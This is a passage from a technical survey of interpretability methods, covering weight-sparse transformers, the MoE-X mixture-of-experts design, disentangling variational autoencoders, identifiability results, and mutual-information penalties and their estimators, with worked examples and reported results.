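For a model of fixed total size, allowing fewer non-zero weights made circuits smaller but raised pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues could reduce both circuit size and loss by widening the model while holding the number of non-zero weights constant. The wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, and each neuron or channel has fewer of them. It can do everything the narrower model could, because it can leave the extra neurons unused.

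Gao and colleagues found that training on more data lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger. They also tested whether they could replace each part's activation with one of just two values, which would make it easier to describe. At a fixed total size, this worked better with more non-zero weights, although the results were noisy. Sparser weights gave smaller circuits, but the individual activations in those circuits could be harder to summarise.

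The increase in computation is much larger than any of these effects. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as a dense model of comparable capability. Much of the difference is due to hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on units designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other units, and scattered non-zero weights make poor use of the fast units. Training also computes a dense table of weight updates at every step, then discards most of the entries.

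Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that some of it would remain, because even a purpose-built chip would need extra space to route each weight separately. They also found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, while GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters. In the larger circuits they studied, some concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other jobs.

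Leo Gao, who led the project, writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that he considers having to pretrain a special model a downside, but accepts it to get very clean circuits. One way around this is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and learn maps, called bridges, that translate between their activations at each layer. In a four-layer pair, changing the sparse model's quotation-mark channel and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. A second edit, to a channel for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest building such pairs for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than covering everything a frontier model does.

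### Getting width from inactive experts

A mixture-of-experts model widens a layer with less computation than a dense MLP of the same width. It replaces one MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) point out that this is mathematically the same as one wide MLP whose hidden vector is all the experts' activations placed end to end, each multiplied by the router's weight for that expert. The weight is zero for experts the router did not choose. Their chess models have eight experts with 2,048 neurons each, so the layer has 16,384 neurons but computes only 4,096 of them for any token.

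They used chess because the board provides facts to check neurons against. They trained models on written game records, then found the neuron that best detects each property of the board. The coverage score averages how well these neurons do, from 0 to 1. In a preliminary test with ordinary MLPs, a layer 16 times as wide as its input scored 0.53. A layer four times as wide, with a sparse autoencoder added to make the total size about the same, scored 0.45.

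MoE-X makes two changes to the usual mixture-of-experts design. Its experts use ReLU instead of GELU, a smoother function that rarely outputs exactly zero. In an ablation, switching to ReLU reduced the average number of non-zero activations from about 4,091 to 166. The router also tends to select experts that are likely to have few active neurons. It estimates this without running the experts, by treating the inputs to an expert's neurons as draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected fraction of active neurons is then Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ = −σ, for example, about 16% of the neurons should be active, or 325 out of 2,048.

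The main chess comparison matched the number of parameters active for each token. Its second score, reconstruction, measured how well the neurons together reveal the board state.

| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Switch, a standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
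| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Nearly all the improvement in coverage came from switching to a mixture of experts. Most of the further gain in reconstruction came from the ReLU experts, which raised the score to 0.829 without the new router. In the dense model, however, ReLU, which makes activations sparse, lowered both scores.

Coverage also favours wide layers somewhat, because it uses the best neuron for each property and a wider layer has more candidates. This effect can't be the whole explanation, since PEER, which has a very large number of tiny experts, scored only 0.323.

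On the OpenWebText dataset, the small MoE-X model had a perplexity of 19.42, compared with 22.83 for GPT-2 small (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). However, MoE-X needs more computation, because it uses 180 million parameters per token while GPT-2 small uses 124 million, and it has to keep all eight experts in memory. The small Switch model did better than both, at 18.36, but the medium MoE-X did better than the medium Switch, with 14.78 compared with 15.43.

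Yang and colleagues then had a language model describe neurons and, in a separate step, predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. The small MoE-X roughly matched a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small. The medium MoE-X did better, but it is a much larger model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

### Whether monosemanticity costs performance

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues introduced the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function meant to make more neurons respond to a single concept. Later papers disagree about whether it hurt performance. Yang and colleagues say it did, while Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say it did not. In the chess experiments, a SoLU model did worse than the GELU model on both measures, with a slightly higher loss (0.216 against 0.213) and lower coverage (0.306). But this is only one small chess model, so it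 is weak evidence about language models.

The argument that monosemanticity hurts performance comes from toy models of superposition, in which sharing scarce neurons can be worth the interference. The slightly higher losses that Jermyn and colleagues found with 256 to 512 neurons fit this account, as does the rise in loss when Gao and colleagues removed more weights from a model of fixed size. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition across small groups of neurons may be inherently useful, in which case some of it would remain however well researchers trained the model.

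However, the toy networks with more than 512 neurons had lower losses when they were more monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues found the same on a harder task, in which the network had to output the absolute values of features. MoE-X also matched or slightly beat the dense chess model.

These results are compatible once we account for the number of neurons. Monosemanticity seems to hurt performance when there are too few neurons, but may not when there are plenty. Extra neurons can require more computation, though MoE-X adds them without increasing the computation per token. Switch achieves almost the same loss as MoE-X with a much lower reconstruction score, so the good performance probably comes from the extra capacity, and the readable neurons are a separate benefit. The toy networks are a cleaner test because the solutions being compared are the same size, but the experimenters knew that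 1,024 neurons were enough for 512 features, and nobody has a comparable count for a language model.

It is also unclear how hard an ordinary model's neurons are to read. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the MLP neurons of existing language models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. This is compatible with the 16-fold difference in circuit size, because they compared neurons with autoencoder features, not with weight-sparse models. But it makes a 100-fold increase in computation harder to justify when an ordinary model's neurons are good enough for the question being studied.

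## Disentangling images with variational autoencoders

Weight-sparse transformers and MoE-X get readable parts from sparsity. Variational autoencoders instead rely on the parts being independent, and their codes are usually much narrower than the data. They also learn to split images directly rather than taking apart an existing network.

A 64-by-64-pixel picture of a white heart on a black background has 4,096 pixel values, but a program could draw it from five facts: its shape, size, angle, horizontal position, and vertical position. Researchers call these the factors of variation. Disentanglement means learning a code in which each coordinate, or latent, changes with one factor and stays roughly constant when the others change.

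### From an image to a code and back

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The first, the encoder, takes an image x and outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each latent j. These define a Gaussian distribution q(zⱼ|x). The VAE then draws a value from this distribution, zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼε, where ε is random noise from a standard Gaussian. The second network, the decoder, turns the sampled code z into a probability that each pixel is white. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

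E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction and is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(z|x)/p(z)) over sampled codes, which is zero only when q(z|x) and p(z) are the same. The latents are independent standard Gaussians under the fixed distribution p(z), called the prior.

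For a single latent, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1, but a latent with those values for every image is pure noise. If μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the term is about 3.8 nats. Encoding a property precisely therefore increases the KL term, and this lowers the total loss only if the reconstruction term improves by more. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the means as the representation.

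### β-VAE and images with known factors

In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) multiplied the KL term by a constant β, usually above 1. They expected the stronger pull towards an independent prior to make the latents follow separate factors. To test this, they generated 737,280 images covering every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 angles and 32 positions along each axis. This dataset later became known as dSprites.

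Their disentanglement score uses pairs of images that share one factor, such as size, and differ at random in the rest. They subtract one image's latent code from the other's, average the absolute differences over many pairs, and train a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from that average. If one latent encodes only size, its average difference is near zero whenever size is the shared factor, so the classifier can easily recognize those cases.

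A β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.2%, compared with 61.6% for an ordinary VAE. Two of the β-VAE's ten latents followed position, one followed size, and two followed rotation, roughly as a cosine and a sine. Two latents for rotation make sense because angles form a circle, as the representations of the days of the week do in some language models.

Principal component analysis, a much simpler linear method, scored 84.9%, well above the ordinary VAE, which is a reason to be cautious about the score. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, found a specific flaw in it. One of their β-VAEs used only three latents, for size and the two positions, and ignored rotation. It still scored 100% on the four factors other than shape, because the classifier could infer that rotation was the shared factor whenever the other three all varied.

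The replacement metric holds one factor fixed and finds the latent that varies least relative to its usual spread. It then assigns each latent to a factor by majority vote, so a factor counts only if it has its own latent.

### Splitting the KL term into three

The KL term penalises two things at once, the information in the code and the dependence between latents. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed how to separate them. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and q(zⱼ) the distribution of latent j alone. For any image and sampled code,

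log [q(z|x)/p(z)] = log [q(z|x)/q(z)] + log [q(z)/∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ log [q(zⱼ)/p(zⱼ)]

This holds because q(z) and the product of the q(zⱼ) cancel, and p(z) is the product of the p(zⱼ). Averaging over images and codes gives

average KL = I(x;z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The first part is the mutual information between the image and its code, the second is the total correlation of the latents, and the third measures how far each latent, taken alone, is from a standard Gaussian.

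Suppose one latent encodes a property with noise σ = 0.1 and has a standard Gaussian distribution over the dataset. Its average KL is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, all of which is mutual information with the image. If a second latent encodes the same property with fresh noise, the total KL doubles to 4.61 nats. But the two latents together carry only 2.65 nats about the image, and the other 1.96 nats are total correlation. Penalising total correlation discourages this duplication.

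Raising β also penalises useful information. Suppose a factor f with a standard Gaussian distribution shifts the image by a·f, and the decoder assumes pixel noise of variance 1. If one latent encodes this factor with noise variance σ², the loss is ½a²σ² − (β/2) ln σ², up to a constant. If β is below a², the loss is lowest at σ² = β/a², and the latent carries ½ ln(a²/β) nats. Once β reaches a², the latent carries no information.

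| β | Information about a strong factor (a = 4) | Information about a weak factor (a = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 nats | 0.41 nats |
| 4 | 0.69 nats | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

This example has no total correlation to remove, so raising β only loses information. Higgins and colleagues found similar losses in real β-VAEs, where high values of β often blurred the reconstructions and dropped factors that change few pixels. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) also explains the trade-off as a loss of information through a code of limited capacity. A related method, AnnealedVAE, gradually raises how much information the code may carry, so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time, starting with the one that most improves reconstruction.

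### Penalising only the total correlation

If the problem is dependence between latents, the extra penalty can apply to total correlation alone, as it does in Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE and Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE. FactorVAE subtracts γ times the total correlation from the ordinary VAE objective, which is equivalent to β-TCVAE with β = 1 + γ.

The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which depends on the codes of every image in the dataset. β-TCVAE estimates q(z) from a small batch. The image that produced z contributes most to q(z), but a random batch would usually leave it out, so the method includes that image and adjusts how much each image in the batch counts toward the estimate. The estimate is still biased but needs no additional network.

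FactorVAE trains a classifier to tell real codes from shuffled ones. Shuffling each latent separately across a batch breaks the dependence between latents but leaves their individual distributions almost unchanged. If the classifier gives probability D(z) that a code is real, the average of log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over real codes estimates the total correlation. In Kim and Mnih's experiments, the estimates were consistently too low, but the true total correlation still fell during training, and more so with a higher γ.

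On dSprites, the best FactorVAE setting averaged about 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's new disentanglement score, compared with 0.73 for the best β-VAE at roughly the same reconstruction error. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of simple rendered scenes, the two methods' best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE reconstructed images slightly better. Neither method reliably captured shape on dSprites, which Kim and Mnih partly attribute to using continuous latents for a factor with three separate values.

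Chen and colleagues measured disentanglement with the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, it takes the information that the most informative latent has about the factor, subtracts the information that the second most informative latent has, and divides by the factor's entropy. β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG of the methods they compared, though some of its runs scored poorly. When they sampled some combinations of factors more often than others, disentangled models became less likely, but β-TCVAE usually still scored highest.

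MIG can penalize a sensible code for an angle. If one latent encodes the cosine of a rotation and another encodes the sine equally well, the gap is zero. The score also depends on good estimates of mutual information. Piras, Peiris and colleagues (2023), in *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability*, fit mixtures of Gaussians to repeated resamples of the data to estimate both the mutual information and its uncertainty.

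It is less clear whether penalising I(x;z) does any harm at its ordinary weight. Chen and colleagues removed that penalty and saw no significant difference in performance. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still calls the penalty's role controversial, and concentrates on splitting total correlation into smaller pieces. One such split groups the latents into pairs, so that the total correlation equals the mutual information within each pair plus the total correlation between the pairs. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) also splits the penalty, using one term mainly to limit how much information passes through the code and another to shape how the latents share it.

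### What happens to spare latents

Researchers rarely know the number of factors, so they often include more latents than they need. A spare latent can match the prior on every image, with μ = 0 and σ = 1. It then adds nothing to any of the three parts of the KL term, and the decoder can ignore it. Higgins and colleagues saw this on dSprites, where the uninformative latents had KL values close to zero. The 2026 framework defines a latent as informative if its average KL exceeds a chosen threshold.

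A wider code need not split images into more parts, but the penalty has to be strong enough to switch off the spare latents. Higgins and colleagues report that wider codes need a higher β, the weight on this penalty. Their plot overstates the effect because it shows β multiplied by the code's width and divided by the number of pixels, which rises with width even if β stays the same. They also found that disentanglement worsened when β was too high, because a code with too little capacity has to mix factors together.

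A model with spare latents can have low total correlation without being disentangled. Kim and Mnih point out that if all but one of the latents match the prior, the total correlation is zero, even if the remaining latent mixes several factors.

### Why images alone cannot fix the axes

Even a code with full information and no total correlation can have the wrong axes. Suppose z₁ controls a shape's size and z₂ its horizontal position, and both are independent standard Gaussians. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

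u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

These are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that rotates u back to z before drawing the image produces exactly the same images with the same probabilities. But changing u₁ alone changes both size and position. The images could equally well have come from either pair of factors, so a method given only images cannot determine which pair is the true one.

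Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution can be re-encoded in infinitely many ways that keep the joint distribution the same but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. The factors need not be Gaussian, because one can convert each to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back.

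The theorem allows success on real images if the method has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, that suits the data. VAEs have an inductive bias. In the earlier linear example, the best noise variance for a latent was β/a². Suppose size and position shift the pixels in perpendicular directions. If both shift the pixels by equal amounts, their latents have the same noise, and rotating the code leaves the objective unchanged. If one shifts the pixels more, the rotated code would need correlated noise. The encoder can't produce this because it adds noise to each latent separately, so the rotated code scores worse.

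In that linear case, the favoured axes are the principal components, the directions along which the images vary most. These may or may not match factors that a person would name. Higgins and colleagues found that their position latents lined up with the horizontal and vertical axes, but they describe this alignment as common, not guaranteed.

### A test with more than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested how well these biases work in practice by training models with six methods, including β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, on seven image datasets. They used six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting, and gave every model the same architecture with ten latents. They computed six disentanglement scores for each model.

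The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. Including penalty strength raised this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Seed and strength together therefore mattered more than the method. In many cases, a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. No method was consistently best.

Locatello and colleagues tried to pick out the good runs without labels, using reconstruction error, the KL term, the overall VAE objective and estimated total correlation, but none of these reliably predicted the disentanglement scores. They also tried choosing a method and penalty strength on one dataset and using them on another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 59.3% of trials when the score stayed the same, and in 54.9% when the score changed too. Even on the same dataset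 with the same score, the figure was only 80.7%, because a run with a new seed could still turn out badly.

The comparison used a fixed range of penalty strengths, so some methods might have done better with strengths outside that range. The datasets were also simple, mostly synthetic images. If anything, that makes the result more worrying, because these methods were designed for clean images with independent factors.

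Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes but raised that of the means, which are the codes people actually use. Sampling noise can hide dependence between the means. For example, if two latents have identical means and noise makes up 90% of each one's variance, their samples have a correlation of only 0.1 and almost no total correlation. Only DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly, kept the total correlation of the means consistently low.

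Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled codes help later classifiers learn from fewer examples. They compared accuracy after 100 examples with accuracy after 10,000 and found no reliable benefit, though they caution that few of their models were well disentangled. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a code can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

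### Adding information to choose the axes

A new penalty on the distribution of codes cannot solve the rotation problem by itself, because total correlation and the match to the prior are the same for z and u, however finely a method divides these terms. Researchers have therefore looked for extra information that distinguishes the true axes.

One source is an auxiliary variable observed with each image, such as the time or place it was taken. This idea comes from independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent signals from mixtures of them. Locatello and colleagues note that recovery is possible for linear mixtures of non-Gaussian signals, but generally not for nonlinear ones. An auxiliary variable can make recovery possible for nonlinear mixtures too.

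Suppose size and position are independent at all times, and both have variance 1 in the morning, but the variance of size rises to 4 in the afternoon. After a 45-degree rotation, the coordinates are still independent in the morning but have a correlation of −0.6 in the afternoon. Requiring independence at both times therefore rules out the rotated axes. The method assumes that the factors are independent once the auxiliary variable, here the time of day, is known, and that this variable affects them in sufficiently different ways. If both variances rose to 4 in the afternoon, the rotated coordinates would be independent at both times, and the requirement would not rule them out.

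Pairs of images can also help identify the original axes. If two images differ only in the position of the shape, one coordinate changes on the original axes, but both change on the rotated ones. A method can look for axes on which few coordinates change within each pair. Such pairs could come from neighbouring video frames or from images that someone has grouped. This works only if the images in each pair differ in few factors, and if the changes vary enough across pairs to separate the factors. If size and position always change together, the pairs provide no evidence for putting them in separate latents.

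A few labelled examples can also settle the choice. A rotation of ten Gaussian latents has 45 free angles, and labels can narrow these down or help choose among trained models. Higgins and colleagues suggested using a small labelled set to choose β. But someone must already know the relevant factors to label them, and Kim and Mnih note that labels are costly, can be inconsistent, and can omit factors that people find hard to identify. If a set has labels only for size and position, it can't be used to check directly how a model has encoded an object's rotation.

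### Looking for agreement between runs

The last option needs no labels. Duan and colleagues proposed training a model repeatedly and preferring runs that resemble each other because, intuitively, there are more ways to mix factors than to separate them. This assumes that mixed codes differ from run to run.

Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, tested agreement at the level of single latents. They trained or obtained groups of 50 models with ten latents each and discarded latents carrying less than 0.01 bits. For any two latents U and V, they computed

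I(U;V) / √(I(U;U′) · I(V;V′))

where U′ is a second noisy sample of the same latent as U, and V′ likewise for V. Two latents that carry the same information score 1, even if they are noisy. A clustering algorithm then grouped latents that recurred across models.

On dSprites, β-VAEs with β = 4 had more informative latents than those with β = 16, but little recurred between runs apart from a group of latents for size. With β = 16, latents for size, horizontal position and vertical position appeared repeatedly, so in this case the latents that runs agreed on did match known factors.

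On Cars3D, a dataset of rendered cars, however, the β-VAEs repeatedly found the same seven pieces of information, but these did not match the dataset's labels. Some encoded parts of the car's identity, which the dataset treats as one factor, and three mixed the car's properties with the camera's position. β-TCVAE and FactorVAE found recognisably similar pieces, but they separated window tint from car colour, which β-VAE combined. A score based on the labels would not have shown this consistency.

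Agreement between runs is evidence that a split is stable, but not that it matches the factors people have in mind. Because the runs share an architecture and similar penalties, a shared bias could lead them all to the same mixed axes. But the dataset's labels are only one reasonable way to describe a car, and some of the pieces, such as colour, were easy to interpret.

Agreement can also be partial. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, β-VAEs repeatedly learned a latent for background colour but divided most of the other information less consistently. A single similarity score for each pair of models would not show this difference.

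Murphy and colleagues also compared whole codes, using five models per setting. The total information was largely consistent between runs, even where individual latents differed. This is almost trivial for Cars3D, because most codes distinguished nearly all of the roughly 18,000 images. On SmallNORB, a dataset of photographed toys, no model captured more than about 80% of the information, but β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs still kept fairly similar information from run to run. For these methods, the random seed seems to affect how a model divides information among its latents more than what information it keeps.

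## Splitting a representation into constrained parts with mutual-information penalties

Disentangling VAEs penalise dependence among all their latents, and training determines what each latent means. A more modest approach divides the code into two blocks and fixes the purpose of one in advance. The constrained block, c, must match something outside the code, such as a human label or a second measurement of the same object. The remainder, r, carries whatever else the decoder needs.

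### The objective and what leaks

Training maximises

I(c;t) − E − λ I(c;r)

where t is the target for c, E is the error in rebuilding the input from c and r together, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some designs replace E with the error on a task, such as naming the species of bird in a photograph.

Suppose the input is a language model's activation vector, and t records whether the text is in French. Without the penalty, c can match the label perfectly while r copies the whole vector, including the information about French. The decoder can then rebuild the vector from r alone, so switching c from "French" to "not French" doesn't change the output. Someone who saw that c was accurate would wrongly conclude that the decoder uses it.

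Information can also leak into c. If c is a real number, the encoder can output 1.00 for a French text and 1.01 for a French text that mentions a dog. c still matches the label to within 0.01, and the decoder can recover both facts. The penalty on I(c;r) doesn't prevent this, because r need not contain anything about dogs.

Too strong a penalty can make the encoder discard other properties that are related to the named one. Suppose half of all texts are in French, and 20% of the French texts mention Paris, compared with 5% of the others. A latent in r that records mentions of Paris has about 0.027 nats of mutual information with c, so a strong penalty pushes the encoder to drop it.

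The encoder could also keep the fact but encode it differently in French texts than in others. It could make r a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, where "mentions Paris" means below 0.2 in a French text and below 0.05 in any other. This r is independent of c and loses no information, but a value of 0.1 means that a French text mentions Paris and that an English text doesn't. Requiring full independence can therefore either remove information or make r harder to interpret.

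### Estimating the penalty

Researchers usually estimate I(c;r) by training a helper network on samples of the two blocks. MINE, a method by Belghazi and colleagues, compares real pairs of c and r with shuffled pairs that come from different inputs. InfoNCE and CLUB make similar comparisons, while an adversary tries to predict c from r. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) analyses MINE in detail.

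| Method | Task of the helper network | Estimate of I(c;r) | Type of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | Give each pair a score f | Average f on real pairs − ln(average of e^f on shuffled pairs) | Lower |
| InfoNCE | Pick the true partner from N candidates | ln N − classification loss | Lower |
| Adversary | Predict c from r | H(c) − prediction loss | Lower |
| CLUB | Model the distribution q of r given c | Average log q on real pairs − average log q on shuffled pairs | Upper, if q is exact |

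Maximising a lower bound on mutual information is safe because the true value is at least as high as the bound, but minimising one is risky because the true value can stay high while the bound falls. Suppose r holds two fair coin tosses and c records whether they match. An adversary that predicts c by adding up separate evidence from each toss does no better than chance, so its estimate is zero. But r determines c completely, so the true value is 0.69 nats. Training can favour such encodings because the encoder's penalty is lower when the adversary fails. A more powerful adversary would find this pattern, but the encoder may then switch to another that the adversary misses.

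CLUB avoids this in principle, because its estimate is never below the true mutual information when it uses the exact distribution of r given c. Driving the estimate to zero then makes the blocks independent. For two standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, the estimate is ρ²/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.1 this is 0.010 nats, about twice the true value, and at ρ = 0.9 it is 4.3 nats, compared with a true value of 0.83.

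In practice q is another trained network, and the guarantee depends on its accuracy. If q ignores c, the two averages are equal and the estimate is zero, however much information the blocks share. One check for any of these methods is to freeze the codes after training and train a new, stronger predictor of c from r. If this predictor fails, that still doesn't prove independence, but at least the encoder wasn't trained against it.

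### Why large values are hard to certify

The InfoNCE loss cannot fall below zero, so the mutual-information estimate cannot exceed ln N, where N is the number of candidates in a batch. With 1,024 candidates, the estimate is at most 6.9 nats, however strongly the variables depend on each other. An estimate of 20 nats would need about 485 million candidates.

McAllester and Stratos proved a broader limit that applies to any method that computes a lower bound from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. For N of at least 50, the lower bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, with probability at least 96%. That is about 19 nats for 1,024 samples and 33 for a million. Certifying 100 bits (69 nats) would take roughly 90 trillion samples.

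This is because a sample contains little information about very rare values. If a distribution has an enormous number of them, N draws will seldom include the same one twice. The sample then looks much like one from a distribution with only about N² values, whose entropy is about 2 ln N. Since the method must be right for both distributions, it can't report a value above about 2 ln N.

A more specific weakness of MINE is that very rare pairs with huge scores can dominate its average of e^f over shuffled pairs. A sample may miss these pairs, since an event with probability 1/N is missing from N samples at least a quarter of the time. McAllester and Stratos found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' proof that a moderate number of samples is enough. They suggest subtracting two entropy estimates instead, which did better in their experiments but gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the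 mutual information. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) describes the same difficulty in terms of the required sample size, which grows exponentially with the mutual information.

These limits mostly affect the reward terms, where the true value may be large. The penalty has a different problem. It is meant to make I(c;r) small, but a lower bound cannot prove that I(c;r) is small.

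### Codes without labels: InfoGAN and Smooth InfoMax

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) ties a small code, c, to the output of an image generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to turn random noise into images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. In an ordinary GAN, individual noise variables need not correspond to recognisable properties. InfoGAN sets aside a few of these variables as c and rewards the generator when another network can recover c from the image. This reward is the adversary's lower bound on mutual information, applied here to c and the image. Maximising it is safe because the true mutual information is at least as large. InfoGAN doesn't need to penalise I(c;r), where r is the remaining noise, because it draws c and r independently.

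On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, c included one variable with ten equally likely values. The bound quickly reached ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the most information such a variable can carry. Each value mostly produced one digit, and matching values to digits gave a classifier with a 5% error rate. Two continuous variables came to control the digit's slant and width.

The ten values came to represent digits because a ten-valued code suited the data and the generator's own biases favored digits, much as a model's biases shape the code in a VAE. The high mutual information alone doesn't explain this, since ten levels of stroke thickness could also carry 2.30 nats.

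*Smooth InfoMax* constrains a whole representation, and training determines which dimensions are used. Denoodt, de Boer and Oramas (2024) cut speech into 10-millisecond patches and trained each module of a network with InfoNCE, so that the module's representation of one patch is informative about the patches soon after it. They started from Greedy InfoMax and added the KL penalty from VAEs.

One experiment tested how widely each network spread its information across dimensions. It compared the representations of two recordings and replaced the dimensions that differed most in the first with their values from the second. It then decoded the result and measured how far it still was from the second recording. With 64 of the 512 dimensions replaced in the last encoder module, 28% of the original difference remained for Smooth InfoMax and 81% for Greedy InfoMax.

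The penalty lowered recognition accuracy from 95.2% to 92.6% on vowels and from 50.0% to 44.5% on whole syllables. All 851 recordings came from one speaker pronouncing nine syllables in a constant tone, so it is hard to know how well the method would work on ordinary speech. Sixty-four dimensions are easier to inspect than 512, but each could still mix several properties, so concentrating the information achieves less than separating it would.

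### Shared and specific parts

A second measurement of the same object can replace a label. For a drug, the two measurements could be its molecular structure and the appearance of cells exposed to it. The constrained block of each measurement's representation should hold what the two share, and the remainder should hold what is specific to that measurement. In *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2024) credit an earlier version of this approach to Sanchez and colleagues (2020), who learned the shared part first and treated the specific part as its complement, using mutual-information estimates and an adversarial loss.

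A clean split of this kind may not exist. In an example from Wang and colleagues, three fair coins A, B and S each show 0 or 1. The measurement X₁ is 1 if S or A is 1, and X₂ is 1 if S or B is 1. S is the shared cause, but when X₁ is 1, we can't tell from X₁ alone whether S or A was responsible.

The mutual information between X₁ and X₂ is only 0.051 nats, while X₁ has an entropy of 0.562 nats. Since X₁ has two values, a code that keeps all of X₁'s information about X₂ must be a full copy of X₁. So a code that keeps the 0.051 nats of shared information also keeps 0.511 nats of information specific to X₁.

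Their method, DisentangledSSL, handles this with an adjustable compromise. The first step learns a shared code c₁ from X₁ by maximising

I(c₁;X₂) − β I(c₁;X₁|X₂)

The second term measures the information c₁ contains about X₁ that X₂ doesn't provide. If a clean split exists, optimizing with any positive β produces it. If none exists, a higher β generally removes information specific to X₁ but also some shared information. In the coin example, a full copy of X₁ scores worse than an empty code once β exceeds 0.1.

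The second step trains the specific code to describe X₁ jointly with the shared code from X₂, while penalising the specific code's mutual information with c₁. The proofs apply to these formulas, but the implementation replaces the last penalty with an orthogonality loss, so the proofs don't guarantee that the trained blocks are independent.

Wang and colleagues tested the shared code by using images of treated cells to identify the drug used. The correct drug ranked first 4.0% of the time, compared with 3.4% when β was zero and 0.3% by chance. On a gene-expression dataset, a version that trained both codes jointly ranked the correct drug first slightly more often than DisentangledSSL (4.7% against 4.5%), but DisentangledSSL did better on longer lists of candidates.

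They also measured how much better a decoder rebuilds the data from both codes than from one. For molecules in the first dataset, the gain in R² was 0.153, compared with 0.130 for the best competing method, which suggests less duplication between the blocks. Both steps need paired measurements, though, and "shared" means shared by those two measurements. What they share may not be a property that anyone would name.

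### Human concepts with a residual

Labels give c a meaning from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues trained networks to predict named concepts, such as a bird's attributes, from an image, and then to predict the answer from those concepts alone. This works badly when the list of concepts is incomplete. Later designs add a residual r to carry the missing information, but the classifier may then ignore the concepts.

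*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola et al., 2023) compared three ways to keep the residual r separate from the concepts c: penalising the covariance between them, whitening them together so that their coordinates become less correlated, and penalising their mutual information, estimated with CLUB. During training, the classifier received the true concepts and its errors did not alter the concept predictor, which removed one route for extra information to enter c.

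Their clearest test used CIFAR-100, an image dataset whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The superclass was the concept, so the residual r had to encode which of the five classes the image showed. They replaced the predicted superclass with either the true one or that of a random image. Separately, they replaced the residual with a random one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

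| Model | No change | True superclass | Random superclass | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| Residual, no penalty | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| Covariance penalty | 60 | 73 | 59 | 2 |
| Whitening | 60 | 68 | 59 | 2 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |

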